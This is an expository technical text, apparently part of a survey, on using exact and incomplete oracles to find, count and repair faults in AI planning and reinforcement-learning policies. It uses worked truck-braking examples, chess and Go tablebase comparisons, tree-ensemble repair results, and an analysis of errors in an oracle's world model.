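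Betten and colleagues use the same idea to build test suites that developers can reuse for many policies. They discard tests that no policy passes, then score each remaining test by the share of policies that fail it, so the highest possible score with five policies is 0.8. They group the tests by the behaviour they provoke and keep only the highest-scoring test in each group. The resulting suites exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy.

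A fixed suite makes bug counts comparable because every policy is tested on the same states. But it favours tests that expose common weaknesses, and a test that only one policy fails can be replaced by a harder one. The suite also leaves out solvable tests that every policy in the set fails, which could be kept if an exact oracle confirmed that they were solvable.

### Do bugs count if the policy never reaches them?

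Random walks can lead to states that the policy would never visit. Steinmetz and colleagues found failures to reach the goal only from such states. They tested only instances that the policy could solve from the ordinary starting position, and every action had a single outcome, so the policy would also reach the goal from any state it visited along the way.

These bugs can still matter. Any arrangement of blocks could be the starting position of another Blocksworld instance, and a single policy learned for the whole puzzle is meant to cope with all of them. A robot may also end up in an unfamiliar state because someone pushed it.

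The case is weaker for the truck that coasts at $(3,4)$, because that bug matters only if trucks can enter the line already moving. A truck that starts at rest at position 0 needs at least $1+2+3+4=10$ units to reach speed 4, so no policy could bring it to $(3,4)$. A random walk from the start would never produce that state, but a tester who chose positions and speeds independently might.

It makes sense to count such bugs, but separately from those found on the policy's own runs. If a tester adds the two counts together, a policy that fails in states it regularly visits can look better than one that fails only in states nobody expects it to reach.

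### What can a clean result show?

Suppose a tester draws $n$ starting states independently, runs the policy once from each and sees no failure. If the policy's true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. It drops below 5% once

$$p>1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 1,000 such runs, the bound is 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million.

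Passing a small number of random tests is weak evidence that a policy is reliable. The spacecraft-landing policy that Mazouni and Gotlieb tested fails on about 0.5% of starting conditions, so it would pass 100 random tests 61% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 600 tests.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the 1,000 runs were all in light traffic, they support no bound for rush hour. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, which rules out most fuzzing campaigns. MDPFuzz derives new tests from old ones, and the random walks start from earlier test states. A tester who wants both bugs and a failure rate should use a fuzzer to find the bugs and a separate random sample to estimate the rate.

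With an exact oracle, the same calculation also bounds the share of states that are bugs. If an incomplete oracle confirms only a fraction $r$ of the bugs in that distribution, the bound after $n$ states without a report weakens to about $3/(rn)$. In VisitAll, two-step lookahead confirmed about a fifth of the avoidable failures, so the bound on the share of such failures would be roughly $15/n$.

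## How large a problem can be checked exactly?

A problem's size is only a rough guide to whether an oracle can check it, because the computation required also depends on whether chance affects the outcomes, how much of the state the agent can observe, whether the quantities are continuous, and which property the tester chooses to check.

### Variables, chance and hidden information

A problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables has $2^n$ possible states, but a planner doesn't have to store them all. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes a method for deterministic problems that needs very little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, the method tries every state as the halfway point and checks whether each half can be done in at most $N/2$ steps. It checks each half by splitting it again in the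 same way.

With 80 variables, the shortest plan has fewer than $2^{80}$ steps, so the method halves it through about 80 levels. It stores only about 80 states at once, which takes less than a kilobyte. But at every level it may have to try all $2^{80}$ states as the halfway point, which would take far too long.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Bylander proved that deciding whether a deterministic problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in this class and at least as hard as any other problem in it.

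When actions are non-deterministic, a plan needs a response to every possible outcome. When the agent can't observe the whole state, it also has to plan for every state it might be in. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, but about $1.8\times10^{308}$ sets of states.

Suppose a robot has to continue along a corridor that forks, and it can't see which branch ends in a drop. It could be in either of two states. Each is safe on its own, because some policy takes the right branch, but no policy is certain to avoid the drop in both. An oracle that computes with the full state would count an unlucky guess as a fault in the robot's policy.

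*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives the complexity of each combination, and *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) covers plans that only have to succeed with a certain probability.

| Problem | What the agent observes | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one starting state | everything | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-deterministic, certain success | everything | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
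| Non-deterministic, certain success | nothing | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Non-deterministic, certain success | part of the state | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |
| Success with at least a given probability | everything | EXP-complete |
| Success with at least a given probability | nothing, or part of the state | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. Rintanen explains that probabilities have this effect when the state is hidden because a longer plan may always raise the chance of success a little, so there is no length at which a program can stop looking. If the plan has to succeed with certainty, the exact probabilities don't matter. The program only has to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of those.

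These results concern reaching a goal. Exponential time is also enough for avoiding failure in a fully observable problem, because Prop-U's running time is proportional to the number of transitions.

A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest problems of a kind grows with their size. For the EXP-complete problems and those below them in the table, it has been proved that no oracle can always give a quick verdict. But the class doesn't predict how long a particular problem will take. Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks are of an EXP-complete kind, yet their oracle decided almost all of the states within a second.

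An individual puzzle can fall in a different complexity class from planning in general. In Blocksworld, finding a plan is easy because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, many of the standard test puzzles are like this, with a plan easy to find but the shortest plan hard to find.

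### Solved games

A solved board game provides a perfect oracle, sometimes for a very large number of states. Garrido Merchán (2026) describes several degrees of solving a game in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*. A solution may give only the winner from the starting position, or also a way to win from there. A tester needs a strong solution, which gives the best move in every legal position.

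Programmers have strongly solved all chess endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They store the results in tablebases, which they compute by retrograde analysis:

1. List every legal position with the given pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
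4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. The unmarked positions are draws.

A capture leads to an endgame with fewer pieces, so programmers compute the smaller tables first. The method is essentially Prop-U with a human opponent in place of chance. Prop-U ran out of memory on Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks, but many chess endgames are small enough to list in full. A king and queen against a king have at most $64\times63\times62$ arrangements, or about 250,000. Seven different pieces have about 3.1 trillion, before removing illegal and mirrored positions, and an eighth piece would multiply that by 57. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

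An oracle can contain mistakes. Garrido Merchán built tables for two small endgames from scratch and, before using them, checked the position counts against someone else's computation and the longest forced mate against a result from a 1970 thesis.

### How close do strong players come to perfect play?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then simulates possible continuations. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared its moves with a tablebase in all three- and four-piece endgame positions where the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

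They tested an early network and a much stronger one from later in training. The table gives the error rates across the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions in total.

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames and 714 in the four-piece ones, or about one in 29,000 positions. A test of 1,000 random positions would have had a 97% chance of finding none of these mistakes.

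More search usually helped, but not always. In one pawn endgame, the strong network's first choice was the winning move, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations, Leela chose a king move that only draws. It settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations, and in another position after about 12,000.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added harder endgames, including a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endgames. It compared the networks of Leela and Stockfish, another leading program, without search. Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of the won positions and 1.07% of the drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. These rates are higher than the 0.23% above, perhaps because the endgames were harder and the researchers set both programs to a lower strength rating. The worst results came in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where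 Stockfish made mistakes 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%.

Go is harder to solve, but late in a game the board can break up into separate areas. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a solver that analyses each area on its own and then combines the results, so it can handle puzzles with solutions of more than 60 moves. The paper tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 published endgame puzzles. With its strong network and a short search, KataGo found a correct move in 74% of them. It also played matches against the solver from a larger and generally easier set of positions, and kept its win 90.8% of the time. In one puzzle, it chose a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search.

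Exact solvers can handle only special positions in Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines a set of full-board problems about whether a group of stones can survive. Earlier methods solved 11 of them, and successive improvements raised the number to 68 and then 83.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained their own AlphaZero-style agents and checked them against exact solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the agents' moves matched the solver's choice, and all 60 games contained at least one mismatch. The solver scores faster wins more highly, so some of the mismatched moves may have been slower wins. Chomp doesn't have this ambiguity, because every position is either won or lost. In this game, players take turns removing part of a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10-by-11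 board, the agents found a winning move only 47.4% of the time when there was one, and their first move was wrong in all 60 games.

These were small agents, so the results don't show how the strongest programs would do. But top programs have done worse than expected when checked against perfect play. Husna and Müller recount that two top programs for the board game awari, believed to be almost perfect, played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

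### Is avoiding failure easier than finding the best plan?

Proving that a state is safe is often easier than proving that a plan is the best, because the oracle only has to find one safe policy, which may loop forever. To prove that a plan is the best, it has to rule out every better one. For the truck at $(3,4)$, braking to a stop at 9 proves that the state is safe. Proving that five moves is the quickest way to the goal requires showing that no plan with fewer moves works.

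But the advantage depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the truck has a limited number of moves and fails if it hasn't reached the goal when they run out. Then $(3,4)$ is safe with five moves left but unsafe with four. Formally, the oracle is still only deciding whether the truck can avoid failure, but this now requires solving exactly the question about the shortest plan. Any limit on fuel, money or time can have the same effect.

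In the worst case, deciding whether any plan exists is as hard as deciding whether a short one exists. Bylander shows that both are PSPACE-complete for deterministic problems in general. Deciding whether any plan exists is easier in problems like Blocksworld, where a simple method succeeds but rarely gives the best plan.

### When outcomes have probabilities

If the tester knows how likely each outcome is, the oracle can compute the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. Let $P^*(s)$ be that probability, with $P^*(s)=1$ for failure states. In every other state,

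$$P^*(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,P^*(s'),$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. As before, the correct values are the smallest solution.

Suppose the truck's brakes fail on one move in ten, independently each time. The worst-case definition would then label every moving truck unsafe, as explained earlier, but the probabilities are more informative. From $(3,4)$, the best policy brakes on every move. There is a 10% chance that the first attempt fails, which takes the truck to $(7,4)$, where it is too late to stop. Otherwise it reaches $(6,3)$, and working through the remaining moves gives a failure probability of 3.7% from there. The total is

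$$0.1+0.9\times0.037\approx13.3\%.$$

Some policy therefore keeps the risk below 20%, but none keeps it below 10%. A policy that brakes at $(3,4)$, coasts at $(6,3)$ and brakes from then on fails 34% of the time, so $(3,4)$ is a bug with a gap of 21 percentage points.

Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, solve equations of this kind, exactly or to within a chosen error. They first have to build a model of the problem that fits in memory. The calculation also offers fewer shortcuts than a search for actions that are guaranteed to be safe. That search can reject an action as soon as it finds one bad outcome, but a calculation with probabilities has to account for how likely and how bad each outcome is.

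The tester also needs the failure probability of the policy under test. A model checker can compute it from the same equation with the policy's action in place of the minimum, but this requires running the network in every state that the policy might reach. At 0.2 seconds per decision, a million states would take 56 hours. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest estimating the probability from sample runs instead.

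A hundred runs would be enough to tell the coasting policy's 34% failure rate from the optimal 13.3%, but detecting the difference for a policy that failed 14% of the time would take about 10,000. Because the policy's failure rate is estimated from runs, the comparison is only statistical, even though the oracle's value is exact.

### A budget for a thousand test states

Even when an oracle takes only a second per state, its verdicts are only part of the total testing time. Suppose a tester has 1,000 states, the policy needs 0.2 seconds per decision, and each run lasts 200 steps. The decision time and run length are typical of the slow networks that Steinmetz and colleagues tested. Suppose also that the oracle decides 990 of the states in one second each and reaches a 15-minute limit on the other ten.

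| Task | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the policy once from each state | 1,000 × 200 × 0.2 seconds | 11.1 hours |
| Decide the 990 easy states | 990 × 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Give up on the 10 hard states | 10 × 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Total | | 13.9 hours |

Running the policy takes most of the time, and 90% of the oracle's time goes to ten states that it never decides. With a small network that needs a millisecond per decision, all of the policy's runs would take only 200 seconds, and the oracle would take nearly all of the total time.

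Generating the states can take longer than judging them. The guided random walks from the previous section run the policy from every neighbouring state at each step. A three-step walk with ten actions at each step needs 30 runs of the slow network, or 20 minutes, to produce one test state. A thousand states would take two weeks. Steinmetz and colleagues allowed five hours to generate up to 200 states and ten hours to judge them. At that rate, generating and judging 1,000 states would take 75 hours.

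Even an incomplete oracle can be slow if it has to run the policy. With ten actions per state, two-step lookahead tries up to 110 alternative runs, which would take over an hour per state at 40 seconds each. An exact safety oracle that never calls the policy could be much faster.

Unlike forward search, a tablebase takes a long time to build, but each lookup then takes almost no time. If a table took ten hours to build and a forward search took one second per state, the table would save time only after 36,000 states. One-second searches of the 20.6 million four-piece positions that Haque and colleagues checked would have taken about eight months.

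### Making a problem small enough

Abstraction simplifies a problem by treating each group of states as a single state. Continuous problems often require it, because a position or speed can take infinitely many values. Suppose the truck moves continuously and can lose one unit of speed per second, so that when it brakes from position $x$ at speed $v$, it stops at $x+v^2/2$. The tester divides positions and speeds into cells and labels a cell safe only if every state in it is safe.

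In the cell with positions from 7 to 8 and speeds from 2 to 3, the slowest, rearmost state stops at 9, but the fastest, foremost state stops at 12.5, so the whole cell counts as unsafe. If the tester halves the width of the cells in both position and speed, three of the four smaller cells are safe. But each halving multiplies the number of cells by four, or by 1,024 if there are ten continuous quantities instead of two.

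The states that a cautious abstraction like this labels safe are all safe, so every bug it confirms is real. But it is incomplete, because it misses bugs in cells that are only partly unsafe. An optimistic abstraction can only prove that a failure was unavoidable. For example, one that ignores brake failures can show that a truck would have crashed even with perfect brakes.

If a policy is meant to work on problems of any size, the tester can check it exactly on small ones. This misses bugs that appear only on larger problems. For example, a truck that starts from rest has to cover 15 units to reach speed 5, so it can't reach that speed on a line of 12 units without passing the end. A policy that brakes properly up to speed 4 but never brakes above it would pass every test that starts from rest on the short line and fail on a longer one.

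The simplest remedy is a time limit, after which the oracle returns "undecided". The tester should count those states separately, since hard states may differ from easy ones. If a policy fails from 300 test states and the oracle confirms 200 bugs, proves 60 failures unavoidable and leaves 40 undecided, the number of bugs is between 200 and 240. Counting the undecided failures as unavoidable would make a policy look better just because its failures were hard to analyse.

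## Can the oracle's findings be used to repair the policy?

Once an oracle has located the faults in a policy's failed runs, the developer has a list of states, each with an action the policy should not take there. The developer can use this list to repair the policy, but the repair may make correct decisions wrong. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues warn of this risk in algorithms that repair neural control policies.

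### The debugging loop

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, automate the process for policies that have to avoid failure. Their loop has four steps:

1. A fuzzer looks for runs in which the policy reaches a failure state.
2. The oracle locates the faults on those runs.
3. A repair step changes the policy so that it avoids every faulty choice found so far, including those from earlier rounds. The loop then returns to step 1.
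4. When no new faults turn up, a verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe. If it finds an unsafe run instead, that run goes back to step 2.

The second step matters because most decisions on a failed run may be fine. In an example from Cascioli and colleagues, a car stops correctly at 17 red lights before it drives too fast. A repair that discouraged every decision on the run would also teach the car to ignore red lights.

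### Forbidding a fault with the smallest change

The policies in this work are tree ensembles. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the speed is below 4, until it reaches a leaf, which holds one number for each action. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees, and the policy takes the available action with the highest total. With 20 trees, only 20 leaves affect the decision in any one state, whereas any weight in a neural network might affect its decision.

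Let $\nu_{l,a}$ be the number that leaf $l$ holds for action $a$, let $L(s)$ be the leaves that state $s$ reaches, and let $F$ be the set of faults. The repair step looks for new numbers $\nu'$ that solve

$$\min_{\nu'}\sum_{l,a}|\nu'_{l,a}-\nu_{l,a}|$$

subject to

$$\sum_{l\in L(s)}\nu'_{l,a}<\max_{b\neq a}\sum_{l\in L(s)}\nu'_{l,b}\quad\text{for every fault }(s,a)\in F,$$

where $b$ ranges over the other actions available in $s$. The constraint requires some other action to beat the faulty one. A standard solver for mixed-integer programs can handle this, using a yes-or-no variable for each rival action to record whether it is the one that wins.

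Suppose a truck policy has two trees and chooses only between holding its speed and braking. One tree tests the truck's speed and the other tests its position.

| Leaf | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Speed 4 or more | 1 | 5 |
| Position below 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Position 5 or more | 6 | 1 |

At $(3,4)$, holding scores $1+7=8$ and braking scores $5+2=7$, so the truck holds. This is a fault because holding moves the stopping point from 9 to 13. If the winning action must lead by at least 1, the smallest repair the solver can make changes the numbers by 2 in total. It could raise the braking number for speeds of 4 or more from 5 to 7, or lower the holding number for positions below 5 from 7 to 5. Either change makes the truck brake at $(3,4)$, but the side effects differ.

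The first change also makes the truck brake at $(6,4)$, where holding was another fault that the tester might not have found yet. The second change leaves that fault and makes the truck brake at $(0,1)$, where holding was harmless. The truck then stays at position 0 forever, which is safe but useless. Since the optimisation minimises only the size of the change, it may return either repair.

The constraint also doesn't specify which action should replace the faulty one. If the truck could accelerate, the repaired policy might do that at $(3,4)$, which is worse than holding. A later round can find and forbid this new fault. As long as the oracle is right, the loop never forbids every action in a state, because a fault starts from a safe state and a safe state has at least one safe action.

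Sometimes no choice of numbers works. Two states may reach the same leaves, so the policy must choose the same action in both, but one fault rules out holding in the first state and another rules out braking in the second. Cascioli and colleagues then add a tree that separates the two states, and they prove that the problem has a solution after finitely many such additions. Each new tree's numbers start at zero, so it changes no decision until the solver adjusts them.

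### When is the loop guaranteed to finish?

With unlimited time and memory, the loop ends with a safe policy under these conditions:

- The problem has finitely many states.
- The fuzzer has some chance of producing each possible run of the policy.
- The oracle finds every fault on a run, and the repair step can fix any set of faults.
- The verifier always reaches a correct verdict.
- Every starting state is safe, which means that a safe policy exists.

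The proof is short. An unsafe run from a safe starting state must contain a fault. Once the loop finds that fault, the policy never makes the same choice in the same state again, and there are only finitely many state-action pairs to forbid.

The last condition is the most restrictive. From an unsafe starting state, a policy can fail without committing any fault. If the verifier finds such a run, the oracle has nothing to fix, so the verifier returns the same run again. Cascioli and colleagues have the program stop when this happens. Fuzzing and repair alone would still eventually remove every fault, but the researchers know of no effective way to prove that none is left.

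A repair that is guaranteed to be safe may still not be what the user wants, because the guarantee doesn't cover reaching the goal. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. If the policy must be certain to stay safe, stepping off the pavement is a fault, so a policy without faults never crosses the road.

### Safer policies, and what they lost

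Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate neural policies on the benchmarks Jain and colleagues had used for testing. The table shows some of the results. "Unsafe" is the share of starting states from which they found the policy could fail, and "goal" is the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Problem | Faults fixed | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Goal before | Goal after |
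|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, five jigs (frames for aircraft parts) | 2,574 | 100% | 0% | 69.4% | 100% |
| One-way truck line, large | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Follow Car | 2,224 | 22.4% | 0% | 77.6% | 100% |
| One-way line with ice and parking, large | 2,431 | 99.9% | 21.1% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Two-way line with ice, small | 989 | 100% | 0% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Blocksworld, variant CI | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
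| Blocksworld, variant CA | 15 | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

Repair often helped the policy reach its goal, since a truck can't make deliveries after a crash. In Blocksworld, repair made the policies less likely to reach the goal because they got stuck in loops. Fixing a single fault in variant CI lowered the rate of reaching the goal by 14 percentage points.

The side effects of changing the leaves seem to be responsible. Cascioli and colleagues also tried a cruder repair, which adds a "penalty tree" for each fault to lower the score of the faulty action only in that state. In variant CI, this repair made the policy just as safe, and 92.8% of runs still reached the goal.

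Cascioli and colleagues conclude that making the policies safer did not reduce goal-reaching except in Blocksworld. This slightly overstates the result. Goal-reaching also fell somewhat on the two-way line with ice, and in four other problems it could not fall because the original policy never reached the goal.

The verifiers proved the final policy safe in six of the 21 problem instances in the main results, including Beluga with four and five jigs. In most of the others they ran out of time or memory. In only one instance, the small two-way line with ice, verification found unsafe behaviour that the fuzzer had missed. Without the verifier, the loop would have stopped there with 29.3% of starting states still unsafe.

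Only one problem, a one-way line with ice, had no safe policy, so its unsafe share had to stay at 100%. The loop still fixed 23 faults in the smaller version, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 88.2% to 90.9%.

The optimisation usually took seconds, but Beluga with five jigs needed 45 hours over 22 rounds. It also needed 19 new trees in addition to the original 20. With six jigs, the oracle had found 6,196 faults when the solver timed out.

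### Retraining from bug states

A neural network has no leaves to edit, unlike a decision tree, and locating its fault isn't enough to repair it. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model tried to repair a network controller in which one output had been changed for the worse. In 18 attempts, it located the fault five times and repaired the network four times. In three of the five attempts where it located the fault, its repair failed.

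The alternative is more training, aimed at the states where the policy does badly. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, do this while the policy is still learning. They use the relaxation oracle from Eniser's 2022 work, adapted to compare rewards instead of failures. Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one easier than the other. After every 2% of training, the oracle runs the current policy several times from both states of each pair. If the policy earns less from the easier state every time, the oracle reports that state as a bug and adds it to a collection.

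Some training runs then start from a state in this collection instead of an ordinary starting state. The probability of this is

$$p=\alpha(1-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest. If three runs in a row earn 1, 0.8 and 0.9, then $\Delta=0.15$. With the usual setting of $\alpha=0.5$, 42.5% of runs start from a bug. When rewards fluctuate more, the policy gets more practice on ordinary starting states. A state that the oracle has reported several times is in the collection several times, so training returns to it more often.

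Eniser and colleagues trained five policies with this method and five without it in each of six simulated domains, then compared policies that earned similar rewards. Policies trained with the method had clearly fewer bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly fewer in two grid worlds. The results were mixed in Bipedal, a walking task, and in Intersection, a driving task where policies trained with the method had more bugs in one reward range. The method also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often, though it always produced some.

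They suspect that unstable training explains part of this. In a hard task, the policy may forget how to act from ordinary starting states while it trains on bugs, and then forget how to handle the bugs. When a task has few bugs, the policy may also memorise those states, so they lowered $\alpha$ to 0.35 in one such grid world.

### Showing the policy how to escape

Starting training from a bug state gives the policy practice but doesn't show it a solution. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) supply one in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. They worked with the video game Super Mario Bros. and a grid world with lava.

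Tappler and colleagues first search for any run that completes the level, backing up whenever the character dies. The places where the search backed up become the test states. The successful run passes through all of them, which is evidence that the policy could have survived there. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines this run to produce many other successful ones. If the policy fails a test, the researchers retrain it on the parts of these runs near the failed state. They gradually raise the share of these examples from zero to a half and take the rest from the policy's own experience, so that the network doesn't change too abruptly.

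On level 4 of the game, the first repair made the policy pass most of the tests it had failed but caused failures elsewhere, leaving it less safe overall. After a second repair, one test still failed in three of the five repetitions. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training didn't make the policy safer on level 3 and could make it less safe on level 4.

*AeroRSI* (2026), which trains drones to follow instructions, describes a similar side effect. Repairs often involve turning, and a policy trained only on repairs also starts turning during the rest of its flight. To counter this, the training mixes in states from successful flights, with the policy's current action as the correct answer. Later rounds also repeat repairs from the previous round so that the policy doesn't forget them.

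### Repairs that leave the rest of the policy alone

Retraining can affect every decision the network makes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this by using a controller made of small lookup tables, which developers can train like a neural network. The controller divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each, so a repair changes the action only in chosen cells.

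The program ReachECO tracks the set of states that the controller might reach at each step. If this set includes a failure state, the program looks for a different action one step earlier. If no action helps, it goes back another step and looks for a safe continuation one step longer. Along the way, it records regions from which failure is unavoidable. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver finally looks for one controller that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original.

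One of the test problems resembles the truck problem. A car must not run into a slower vehicle ahead, and in some states even full braking comes too late. A formula gives the exact boundary of these states, so Kresse and colleagues could measure how much identifying them speeds up the repair. On a smaller range of starting states, verification and repair took 163 seconds when the program had only the definition of a collision, 29 seconds when it also recorded unavoidable failures as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had the exact boundary.

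On the full range and with the exact boundary, ReachECO made the controller safe while changing about 8% of its behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures also made it safe, but changed 97% of its behaviour. Without the boundary, ReachECO still repaired all five controllers, trying only full braking as the alternative action. One fine-tuning method for ordinary neural networks, also used without the boundary, never produced a controller that passed every safety test.

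ReachECO has a guarantee similar to the debugging loop's. Any controller it returns is safe in the model, either for a fixed number of steps or forever. If it tries every action and its solver doesn't time out, it finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximation of the dynamics. So far it has handled only problems with a few continuous quantities.

The program's repairs are not evidence that the controller had a bug. In one driving problem, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the program couldn't prove it safe, so it changed 39 cells. Those cells may have contained rare failures, or the approximation may have been too cautious.

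### Training on the test

A policy repaired on the oracle's findings will do well when retested on the same states, but it may be no safer on others. In Follow Car, the penalty trees removed all 2,224 faults that the loop had found, yet the policy was unsafe on 22.4% of fresh starting states, the same share as before. The leaf repair fixed the same faults and left the policy unsafe on none of 10,000 fresh starting states, so the true share is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

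The studies differ in how well they separate repair from evaluation.

| Study | States used for the repair | Evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cascioli and colleagues | up to 10,000 starting states | 10,000 other starting states, or all of them if there are few |
| Eniser and colleagues | pairs generated before training | bugs among the same pairs; reward from ordinary starts |
| Tappler and colleagues | failed tests near one successful run | the same tests; reward over whole episodes |
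| Kresse and colleagues | every state the controller might reach | a proof that covers all of them |

In Beluga and Blocksworld, Cascioli and colleagues repaired and evaluated the policies on the same starting states. This is harmless because those were all the starting states, but it would be a problem if anyone used the result to predict how the policy performs with more blocks.

Eniser and colleagues do not describe a second pool of pairs, so some of the improvement in Lunar Lander and Highway may come from policies that learned the test states. Tappler and colleagues also measured reward. On level 3, their first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the policy now died at a point that none of the tests covered. They added successful runs from near that point, and the second repair raised the reward while keeping test failures rare.

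Zhu and Chang (2026) point out in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* that edits to a policy are hard to evaluate when nobody has labelled the right action in each state. An exact safety oracle can provide such labels for as many new states as the tester has time for. The cleanest procedure is to set aside some starting states for testing before the first repair, and to draw new ones if the developer has used the results on them to adjust the method.

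Fresh states don't help if the oracle itself is wrong, and its errors do more damage in some kinds of repair than in others. When an oracle wrongly flags a good action as a fault, the debugging loop forbids that action in every later round. The same error does much less harm when the developer only uses the state as a starting point for training, since the rewards still come from the simulator. This helps Eniser and colleagues, whose oracle can report bugs by chance. If a policy did equally well from both states of every pair and the oracle ran it five times from each, the oracle would still flag about one pair in 32 as a bug.

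*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a check earlier. A language-model agent proposes several corrected versions of its own failed run, many of which are unsafe, incomplete or mere refusals. A verifier scores each version before any can be used as training data. This stops the agent from confirming its own mistakes, but it can still learn the verifier's mistakes through training.

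Faults that the oracle misses can remain in the policy after repair and verification. If the oracle's model of the truck line omits ice, the oracle will never report a policy that brakes too late on an icy road, and a verifier that uses the same model will certify that policy as safe.

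## What happens when the oracle's model of the world is wrong?

An exact oracle's results are guaranteed to be correct only for its model. If the model differs from the world in which the policy acts, the oracle can report a bug when no policy could have done better, or miss a bug when another policy would have avoided the failure. The kind of modeling error determines which of these happens.

### Errors that accuse and errors that excuse

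The oracle gives unsafe states the value 1 and safe states the value 0, and computes these values by taking a minimum over actions and a maximum over outcomes. An extra action in the model can only lower the minimum, so it can make an unsafe state look safe. An extra outcome can only raise the maximum, so it can make a safe state look unsafe. A missing action or outcome has the opposite effect. The table shows all four cases for the truck, using an emergency brake that cuts the speed by two units in one move.

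| Error in the model | Truck example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An action the world lacks | Only the model has an emergency brake | (7, 4) looks safe, so the oracle reports false bugs |
| A missing action | Only the real truck has an emergency brake | (7, 4) looks unsafe, so the oracle excuses real bugs |
| An extra bad outcome | Brakes can fail once in the model but never in the world | (3, 4) looks unsafe, so the oracle excuses real bugs |
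| A missing bad outcome | Brakes can fail once in the world but never in the model | (3, 4) looks safe, so the oracle reports false bugs |

The last row is the most worrying one, because people who write models tend to describe how things are supposed to work. When a braking attempt fails at speed $v$, the truck advances $v$ units without slowing down, and its stopping point rises by $v$. The worst time for this is the first attempt, when the truck is at its fastest. If one attempt may fail, a state is therefore safe exactly when

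$$x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}+v=x+\frac{v(v+1)}{2}\le 12.$$

For $(3,4)$ the left-hand side is 13, so the truck was already lost in the worst case, meaning no policy was certain to stop it in time. An oracle that assumes perfect brakes computes a stopping point of 9 and classifies the state as safe. If the policy coasts there and overshoots, the oracle reports coasting as the fault, which is wrong by the worst-case definition.

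Coasting was still worse than braking. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing until one fails, and none fail after that, braking from $(3,4)$ overshoots only 10% of the time, when the first attempt fails, while coasting always overshoots. A tester who used the probability of overshooting as the objective would report the same bug, and this difference in probability would be a better reason for reporting it.

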